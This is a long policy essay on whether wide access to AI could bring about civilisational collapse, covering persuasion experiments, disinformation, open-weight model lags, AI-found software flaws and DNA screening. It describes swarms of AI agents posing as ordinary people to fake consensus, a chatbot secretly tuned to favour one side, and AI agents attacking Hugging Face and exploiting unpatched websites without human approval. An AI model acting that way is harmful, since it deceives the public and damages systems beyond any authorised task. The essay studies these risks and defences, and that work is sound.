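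Recovery also depends on where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, while a village of a thousand would have less than a 10% chance of having even one. Many survivors might never find each other. If the same number survived because whole islands and remote towns had kept the disease out, they would still have families, farms and people who knew how to work together. Survival by whole communities is more likely after a pandemic, because isolation protects everyone in a community at once.

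Slow recovery would leave people exposed to other dangers. Suppose the survivors faced a 1% chance of extinction in each century until they had rebuilt. The total risk of extinction would be about 9% if rebuilding took 930 years and about 60% if it took 9,200 years. Nobody knows the right rate, and it would probably fall as the population grew and spread out. Still, this is a better argument for pessimism than the claim that industry could never return, because it requires only that recovery take long enough for another disaster to kill the survivors first.

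## Whether manipulation and disinformation could bring a society down

People have to work together to recover from a disaster, and some researchers fear that AI could destroy their ability to cooperate even if nobody uses a weapon. They worry that AI will make skilful manipulation so easy that people can no longer agree on what is true. Such a society might be unable to choose a government that everyone accepts, follow health advice in an epidemic or respond to an attack.

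If manipulation and disinformation brought a society down, the damage would build up over years, and no single lie would be decisive. No one would have to intend the collapse. The harm might come from the combined actions of people trying to win an election, sell something or embarrass a rival country, who far outnumber the very few who want to kill most of humanity.

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call what is at risk "epistemic security". A society has epistemic security if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. After workshops on imaginary crises, Seger and colleagues described four weaknesses in modern democracies. Hostile people and people who spread falsehoods by mistake can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. There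 is so much information that essential facts may not reach those who need them. Close-knit communities reject whatever challenges their views. It has also become harder to tell which sources deserve trust.

All four weaknesses existed before chatbots. AI could make them worse, but it would not be the only cause if they led a society to fail. The workshops were also about whether democracies can act in time during crises such as pandemics, and a failure to do so would be far less severe than the end of civilisation.

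### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to connect this kind of damage to existential risk. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up.

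She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

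In this story, disinformation makes people worse at coping with a blackout they might otherwise have got through, but it does not start the collapse. Much of the other damage is not misuse in the sense used here, since ordinary businesses cause the job losses and governments carry out most of the surveillance. Even if the story were likely, wide access to AI would explain only part of the collapse.

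Persuasion could lead to permanent collapse only if several things were true, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Link in the chain | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|
| AI can change what a person believes | Large experiments |
| People who want to mislead the public can reach enough of it, often enough | Studies of past campaigns and elections |
| Manipulation makes people distrust one another and their institutions | Little evidence that separates AI from other causes |
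| A distrustful society fails to act together in a crisis | Accounts of individual crises |
| The failure spreads until organised society collapses | Imagined scenarios |
| Nobody ever rebuilds | No direct evidence |

### Experiments on persuasion

Early fears centred on personalised persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that it could be a "dramatic force multiplier", and that AI systems might change mass opinion quickly by talking to millions of people directly instead of waiting for them to persuade one another.

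In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

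One of the most persuasive models, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence helped much more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

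Hackenburg and colleagues also paired a small open-weight model with a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the previous August's version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Many small models can run on a laptop, so skilled persuasion is already available to almost anyone who wants it.

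At the beginning of 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported only that AI-generated content can be as effective as human writing in experiments. Later that year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

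The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
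| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so that row adds up to slightly more than the others.)

No human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

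The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to a debater's length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

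In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7p.

Together, the studies leave little doubt that AI can persuade people in conversation. They are weaker evidence that it can change the beliefs that hold a society together. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after a quarter of an hour may not change their mind about whether elections are honest. The debaters had also picked the questions they expected to argue most persuasively, so people may be fairly easy to move on those ten policies. AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

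### How quickly people drift back

The accumulative hypothesis holds only if damage builds up faster than it fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, questioning 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up of the donation experiment, after about four and a half months, found no remaining effect from either.

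So most of the change disappears within months, though a little may last. What remains could still matter if people talked to persuasive AI often. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone 13 points, and 40% of that shift is left a month later. If the effects simply add up, the total shift levels off at about 22 points just after each conversation and about 9 points just before the next. Someone could keep opinion shifted this way, but only by continuing to persuade people. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up like this.

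### Supply, demand and attention

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made one of the best-known arguments against these fears in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They doubted that it would matter much if AI made misinformation more plentiful, better made or more personalized.

They argued that the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone could read, yet most people see very little of it. A small minority see a lot, and they tend to look for it because it fits what they already believe. More misinformation would not change that minority's demand or win the attention of everyone else. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes with older software, but often did not bother because crude ones worked well enough. Tailored messages would still have to reach the right people, and research on targeted political advertising had mostly found small effects.

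Russia's online campaign during the 2016 American election supports them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are very worried about AI propaganda, but they report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Russian material and that researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the Russians also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, which is harder to measure.

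The 2024 elections were the first big test of disinformation made with modern AI. Fake videos and recordings appeared in Taiwan, India, Indonesia, the United States and elsewhere. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections, and found no evidence that they had changed any result. Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, informally applied the marginal-risk test to 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world. They found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

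These studies are good evidence that the flood of decisive deepfakes many people predicted for 2024 did not arrive. They are weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because a shift of half a percentage point is very hard to detect in a real election. They also counted public fakes, so they would have missed private conversations, which researchers can't observe. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so the next elections may involve a kind of influence these studies did not measure.

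The persuasion experiments answer part of the case that Simon, Altay and Mercier made. They confirm that tailoring adds little, but they also show that a long, fact-filled conversation with an AI can be more effective than a better-made fake. They do not show whether AI could get people's attention, because the researchers paid for it. Participants earned about £12 an hour and, in the policy experiments, typically talked for 14 minutes, which is longer than almost anyone gives a stranger's political message. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the number of people who see a message usually varies much more than how persuasive it is.

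To use invented numbers, suppose that a conversation with AI changes one vote in 20. A campaign that got 1% of voters to have one would change 0.05% of votes, which could decide only an extremely close election. If the campaign got enough attention for half of all voters to have the same conversation, it would change 2.5% of votes, enough to decide many elections.

Some companies already have attention on that scale. At least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some of them ask about politics. These users choose to have the conversation, so nobody needs to pay them to. A company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to favour one side could reach far more people than any propagandist with an open-weight model. That would be a serious abuse of power, but the danger would come from a few companies controlling the most widely used systems.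 Wide access to AI models would, if anything, reduce that danger.

### Crowds of invented people

Someone without a popular chatbot might get round the problem of getting attention by making it look as though everybody already agrees with them. Schroeder and colleagues, including Bostrom, warn about "swarms" of AI agents that pose as ordinary people online. One person could run thousands of these agents, each with a lasting identity, a memory and its own writing style. The agents would adjust to how people responded while working towards the same goal.

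Older fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same thing at the same time, and a swarm could avoid that. It could join many separate communities, introduce the same idea into each in local language, and make it seem that people of all kinds had come to believe it independently. Schroeder and colleagues call this a synthetic consensus. People often judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could influence them without holding their attention for 14 minutes. It could also harass journalists and officials until they withdrew from public life.

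Agents can coordinate in large numbers, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face, but that was an attack on computers. That a swarm can change what a population believes is still a prediction. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms from swarms are conditional and depend a lot on how social media companies design and police their platforms. Real people also have to notice the fake accounts, and most new accounts have few followers.

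Distrust might limit the effect. Once people expect fake crowds, a crowd should impress them less, and Schroeder and colleagues see signs that people are becoming more sceptical and moving to private groups and verified news outlets. This distrust would protect people from particular lies, but it could also cause the harm at issue. A person who assumes that everything online is fake will ignore true warnings too, and can dismiss any real opponent as a bot. Some propagandists might be glad if people discovered their swarm, because the discovery would spread as much doubt as the lies.

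The other possible limit is counter-persuasion. If every party, company and government has persuasive AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and accurate claims persuaded people about as well as inaccurate ones, so honest persuaders have no obvious disadvantage in conversation. Schroeder and colleagues are less hopeful about social media, where anger and fear spread faster than careful argument and honest campaigners will not impersonate people. Cancelling out may not help much, because if half a country talks only to AI that favours one side and half to AI that favours the other, the two halves will move apart even though average opinion stays the same.

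### From distrust to failure in a crisis

No experiment has shown that AI manipulation lowers trust across a whole society. The persuasion studies measured opinions about policy, and a person can change their mind about a tax without losing faith in the courts. Trust is already low in many countries. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) reports that only 43% of Britons think their government is trustworthy. But people also distrust governments because of scandals, broken promises and falling living standards, and nobody has worked out how much of the decline in trust is due to disinformation, let alone to AI.

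The largest recent loss of trust in an election did not require AI. Many Americans came to believe, without evidence, that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, mainly because the losing candidate and his allies kept saying so. They already had the attention of millions. Schroeder and colleagues accept that domestic politicians are often among the biggest sources of misleading information. AI may make politicians more dangerous, but the main constraint is still reaching an audience.

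There is better evidence that false information can make a crisis worse. *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, by the Cambridge research centre CSER, reports that falsehoods about cures, face coverings and the origin of COVID-19 made it harder to coordinate a response. Seger gives two smaller British examples. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led Metro Bank customers to withdraw their money, although the bank was solvent. In 2024, officials were slow to release information after a violent attack in Southport. People filled the gap with invented stories about the attacker's identity, and anti-Muslim and anti-migrant riots followed.

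The Metro Bank rumours show how a lie can do damage out of proportion to the number of people it convinces. A customer who knows a rumour is false still has a reason to withdraw her money if she thinks other customers believe it, since a real rush of withdrawals can bring down a sound bank. Panic buying and revenge attacks can spread in a similar way. In situations like these, the small and short-lived effects that experiments measure might be enough to cause such damage.

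Seger and 30 experts developed this idea in workshops in September 2025. In one of their scenarios, a hostile state spends months undermining confidence in British banks. People then learn of small but real thefts from accounts and take them as proof of a cover-up. Fake videos of trusted financial experts spread the panic, banking apps fail under the load, and the government's rescue of one bank convinces the public that the whole system is failing. Each step has some precedent. But experts who set out to describe how things could go wrong can usually do so, and the exercise does not show how likely it is that all the steps would happen in order. Seger describes the problem as tractable, which implies that a society could still deal with it.

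In the real cases, the damage was contained. Metro Bank stayed open, and the riots of 2024 ended within about two weeks. Central banks can lend to a bank that is losing deposits, and police can arrest rioters. The American transfer of power in 2021 went ahead despite a violent attack on the Capitol. The next crisis may not be contained, but anyone who argues that failures would spread until society collapses has to explain why these did not.

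Propaganda can contribute to mass killing. In Rwanda in 1994, radio broadcasts urged listeners to kill their neighbours during a genocide in which at least half a million people died. But soldiers, officials and organised militias did much of the killing and directed much of the rest, and an outsider with a chatbot would have none of them. Terrible as the losses were, Rwanda has a functioning state today.

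### Whether the damage could become permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think that a future collapse might spread further than past ones, but not that it would be permanent. Interconnection can also help recovery, because regions that are less badly hit can help the others.

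She does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and says researchers still need to model how different kinds of damage reinforce one another, check the models against history, and look for warning signs that a society is close to a tipping point. Without such a model, nobody can say how much distrust would bring a society down. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists threats to reliable information among the risks already causing harm, and puts existential risks in a separate category, whose triggers it calls insufficiently understood.

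Another argument for permanence is that trust, "once lost, becomes far harder to rebuild", as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) puts it. This is plausible, but Full Fact asserts it without measuring it, and lost trust can at least partly recover. In American polls, the share of people who trusted the federal government most of the time fell from about three-quarters in 1964 to about a quarter in 1980, then recovered to around four in ten by the mid-1980s. For the damage to be permanent, distrust would also have to outlast the collapse it caused. A few thousand survivors in a farming town would have no social media and would mostly know one another, so AI disinformation probably wouldn't be what kept them from rebuilding.

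Nobody has shown how the kind of persuasion researchers can measure would lead to an irreversible collapse. Manipulation could most plausibly do permanent harm by helping a government entrench itself, rather than by causing disorder. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people who lost confidence in courts and electoral commissions might accept "emergency" measures such as postponed elections. A government that took power this way, and then used AI to watch its citizens and shape their beliefs, might be very hard to remove. If such rule were permanent and worldwide, it would count as an existential catastrophe, but wide access to persuasive AI would make it harder to maintain because opponents would have the technology too.

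Manipulation could also increase an existential risk from another source. The critic of Ord who put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1 in 500,000 assumed a 10% chance that the public-health response would fail in every major country. If disinformation raised that to 20%, his estimate would double to 1 in 250,000. Someone who starts with Ord's much higher estimate would have more reason to worry about the same effect. Even in a pandemic that posed no existential risk, many more people could die if some had learned to distrust all warnings and ignored the true ones.

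## Whether defences can keep pace with wide access

The first AI system that can plan a cyberattack or troubleshoot a laboratory protocol is expensive to build. Within a year or two, other companies can build one as good for much less, and some publish the weights. Keeping a dangerous capability away from most people therefore tends to work only for a while. Much of the dispute about misuse is over how long that is, and what software companies, hospitals and governments could do in the meantime.

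### Why restriction runs out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the reasons for fearing a catastrophe, including that advanced AI could make hugely harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that one success might kill millions. But she doubts that stopping such AI from spreading is the answer. She mainly criticises the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into models.

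The most powerful AI model always needs an enormous amount of computing power, so a government can keep track of who could build it by watching a few companies. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In Toner's terms, the most powerful model is a frontier target for policy, while a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, is a fixed-capability target.

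Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model good enough for some attack costs $100 million to build, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After four years it would cost about $1.2 million, which a small company could afford. After six it would cost about $140,000, and a government that began by monitoring five companies would have to monitor anyone who could raise that much.

Toner asks what would have happened if the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb had kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors could have tracked large stocks at first, but eventually they would have had to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would have become more intrusive and less effective every year.

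She calls the time between the first dangerous model and widely available copies an "adaptation buffer", when governments and others know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies rebuild their security. For biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and building factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

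Toner would lengthen the buffer by having developers hold back open versions of a dangerous model for a time and by having researchers get better at predicting which capabilities are coming. So she supports some restriction, as long as its purpose is delay.

### How long the interval is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The figure comes from an index that combines many tests of general ability.

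The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.AI, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model it matched.

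The gap may not be shrinking steadily. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch AI and the institute use different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Models only months apart can also differ greatly in ability. Closed models improved suddenly in April 2026 with Mythos and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict when open models will make the same jump. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI and AISI later found the same of Kimi K3, which set a new record for open-weight models but could not complete the hardest tasks. Defenders may therefore have more time than usual after a big jump, but they can't count on it.

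Some defences take much longer than others. For software, the table's repair times come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and its attack times come from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mythos turns a published Windows fix into attack code | 31 minutes for a first demonstration, up to 5.7 hours for a full attack |
| Developers write a fix for a serious flaw that Mythos found | 2 weeks on average |
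| Researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw | 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix |
| Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to first British and American authorisations | About 11 months |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from genetic sequence to a first dose for half the world | Nearly 2 years |

If a defence takes *D* months to put in place and open models follow *L* months behind closed ones, the work has to start *D* − *L* months before the closed model appears. With a six-month lag, a company that needs two months to repair its software can wait until the closed model appears. A government that needs three years to build vaccine factories must start two and a half years before then, which is why Toner emphasises prediction so much.

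She admits that the buffer may be too short. AI could progress so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone could find a way to make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### What defenders did with Mythos

Hacking is the best test so far of whether people can use the interval well. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or maintain important software. In May, it said that no developer, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It gave access to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

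In just over a month, the first partners found over 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Large companies could pay engineers to repair their own products, but much of the internet also depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain in their spare time. When Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, some of the volunteers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. By late May, the volunteers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

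By 2 November, according to its running count, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. Its models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet checked. The backlog had clearly grown since May, although the May and November shares do not cover quite the same flaws. Fixes also protect only the people who install them.

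Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its data without seeing the details. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection by publishing details of some flaws, along with coded records that will let outsiders check the rest later. The security company VulnCheck went through the records and found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. This suggests that other people were finding the same flaws independently, and that attackers could too.

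The slow pace of repairs is probably a better guide to the problem than the disputed number of discoveries. In the early months of the programme, the shortage shifted from people who could find flaws to people who could check and repair them. AI can help with this work too. Anthropic says companies used one of its publicly available models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were this fast mostly because they were working on their own code.

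### What attackers did

In March 2026 Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates computer break-ins, still said it did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI had directly caused breaches. Two months later, Google found the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*).

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's count of flaws that attackers actually used also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The number of these that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 to 75. Software makers and researchers published twice as many flaws in August as in January, and attackers used only about one in 431 of those published during the year.

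Google thinks AI may have helped attackers move faster but has not shown that it caused the increase. Finding flaws can help both defenders and attackers. For example, an AI research agent found a flaw in a product that companies use for remote access, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of the flaw's publication.

Attackers gain most from flaws that already have a fix. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to everyone, and many organisations take weeks to install it because they have to test it first or shut systems down. *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (Hindustan Times) describes a system that Google discovered in November 2026. The system read newly published fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at websites that had not updated, without a person approving each step. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*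 (Zorz, 2026), from the same month, describes AI agents that failed for a day to break into a medical imaging application, then succeeded through a previously unknown flaw.

In October, researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per release. Axios reported in June that Mythos had done something similar in Anthropic's tests. The experiments were different, but this looks very much like what Toner predicted. An ability that Anthropic had restricted in April was at least partly available to everyone within seven months.

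### The comparison with older bug-finding tools

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare models like Mythos with fuzzers, older bug-finding programs that became standard tools for defenders.

The comparison has held up well for companies like Mozilla, which got the new tool before attackers did. Each repair is permanent, so software should eventually become safer if AI finds flaws faster than programmers create them.

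The comparison with fuzzers is weaker once someone has found a flaw. A fuzzer makes a program crash, but it has usually taken a skilled person to turn the crash into an attack. Newer AI systems can do that work and then carry out the attack. They also find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, and small organisations may not install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and want public money to pay for testing those organisations' systems.

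It is also unclear whether giving everyone the same model helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that works against one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, because Hugging Face has engineers who can run such a model and many hospitals don't.

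So far, the attacks in these reports have led to stolen data, hijacked servers and hidden back doors. These crimes are serious but much like earlier ones, as we would expect if this were an ordinary dual-use problem. But the record covers less than a year, and most of it comes from before open-weight models could match Mythos.

### Why biology may be different

A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but a vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured, then given to people one at a time. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed for a new disease, arrived after the first waves. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pathogen, but the omicron variant infected a quarter of the US population in about that time.

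Fixing a flaw in software such as Firefox removes it for good, whereas a vaccine against one virus may do nothing against the next. Defences that work against many pathogens are therefore especially valuable if people can design new pathogens. Masks and air filters are the clearest examples, since a good filter removes airborne particles whatever virus they carry.

Providing clean air takes time, though. Someone can put a portable filter in a classroom in a few minutes, but there are not nearly enough filters for every classroom, office and bus. Owners usually keep a building's ventilation system for 15 years or more. A government could use a six-month delay to buy some filters and masks, but it would have to start years earlier to improve most buildings.

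For some biological knowledge, the interval before wide access may already be over. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical biology and troubleshooting. About four months before that release, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists. Toner thought in 2025 that the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. The Active Site trial found that a model that answers questions well does not necessarily make a novice succeed in a laboratory, so attackers may still lack much of what they need. But governments can no longer plan on keeping this kind of advice private.

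Governments have a better chance of controlling materials than of controlling AI models, because no one can download physical DNA, laboratory equipment or living cells. Toner's story about uranium illustrates why restrictions on AI models weaken over time and why restrictions on scarce physical goods can last. This advantage may shrink if machines that make DNA become cheap and common, because governments would then have many more owners to regulate.

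### DNA-order screening

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *To defend against malicious AI* (Ali Nouri, 2025) suggests putting an AI model inside the production process to stop production when a request looks dangerous, and compares this to the software banks use to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

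Screening costs little compared with new vaccines and places most of the burden on a fairly small industry. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a screening law and better-protected closed models together to remove most of the extra risk from AI. But screening in practice fell far short of that, since 36 of 38 companies filled a test order they should have caught.

The legal basis for screening has been weak. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. The rules did not cover privately funded purchases and were not due to take effect until spring 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days. That deadline passed without a replacement, although the administration's July 2025 AI plan supported mandatory screening for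 federally funded institutions.

Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that includes security checks, but such proposals usually take years to become law. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still listed better screening as a task for governments.

Technical difficulty caused none of this delay, since companies that wanted to screen orders had been doing so for years. On this evidence, the political process may take longer than open models take to catch up with closed ones, even for a defence that nearly all sides support.

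Safeguards on the models add some protection, but determined users sometimes get past them, and no developer can enforce them on a model that other people have downloaded and changed.

### What each approach asks for

| Approach | What it requires | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting restriction | Control of chips, model weights and open releases | Honest users lose access, and controls have to grow as costs fall | One capable model leaks, or someone builds one cheaply |
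| Delay and adaptation | Early access for defenders, forecasts and urgent repairs | Honest users wait, and governments pay for the repairs | The work takes longer than the delay |
| Resilience with few limits on AI | Better security, screening, stockpiles and outbreak detection | Many organisations have to spend money for years | Attackers get the tools before the work is finished |
| Preventive policing and global governance | Constant surveillance and an authority that can overrule states | Privacy and political freedom | Whoever controls the system abuses it |

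The middle two approaches differ little in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short restrictions can help defenders, and Toner thinks delay is useless unless people act during it. Toner also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want only to hold back open models for a year or two. She thinks some of them talk about terrorists because their greater fear, losing control of AI, sounds less respectable.

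Delay would have fewer downsides if developers chose it themselves. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones partly because companies decide to publish them. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, helped Tse and colleagues write a framework for deciding when to publish a model. Its four considerations include society's resilience, so a company using it could hold back a model until defenders had caught up.

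Governments have few ways to require such a delay. Zhang observes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have called restricting open-weight releases one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models has so far not covered open ones. A rule in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish.

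Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience is politically difficult. It needs legislators, agencies, local governments and thousands of companies to work together, and the American government is not good at that kind of coordination. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Restriction can also seem fairer than asking a hospital to pay for better security, because it puts the burden on the companies that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that governments will choose restrictions because they are easier.

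Patching, screening and vaccines reduce the number of successful attacks and the harm from each one. That is not enough for someone who believes that misuse could end civilisation. If a single successful attack could do so, a defence that stops 99 attackers out of 100 would only delay that outcome, unless attempts were extremely rare.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the extreme case, a technology that lets almost anyone destroy civilisation. He argues that society would then need to prevent nearly every attempt, which he calls preventive policing. As an illustration, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs of dangerous work and alerts officers, who can check for themselves and send someone to intervene.

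One country could not protect itself this way if another let people build the weapon, because a plague would cross the border. Bostrom therefore also considers global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. It would help with other dangers too, such as an arms race that no country can safely leave.

He offers these as possible responses to an extreme threat, not as a plan for governments to adopt now, and acknowledges that they could lead to terrible oppression. He also discusses building the surveillance system in advance and switching it on only if someone discovers such a technology. That would save time in an emergency, but having the system ready could tempt leaders to use it for other purposes.

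Even an honest police force would struggle to investigate everyone the software flagged. Suppose one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, which would be 8,000 people worldwide. If the software wrongly flagged just one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would flag about 8 million of them. Officers would have to quickly investigate around 1,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. The innocent people would include many scientists, because their work looks the most suspicious.

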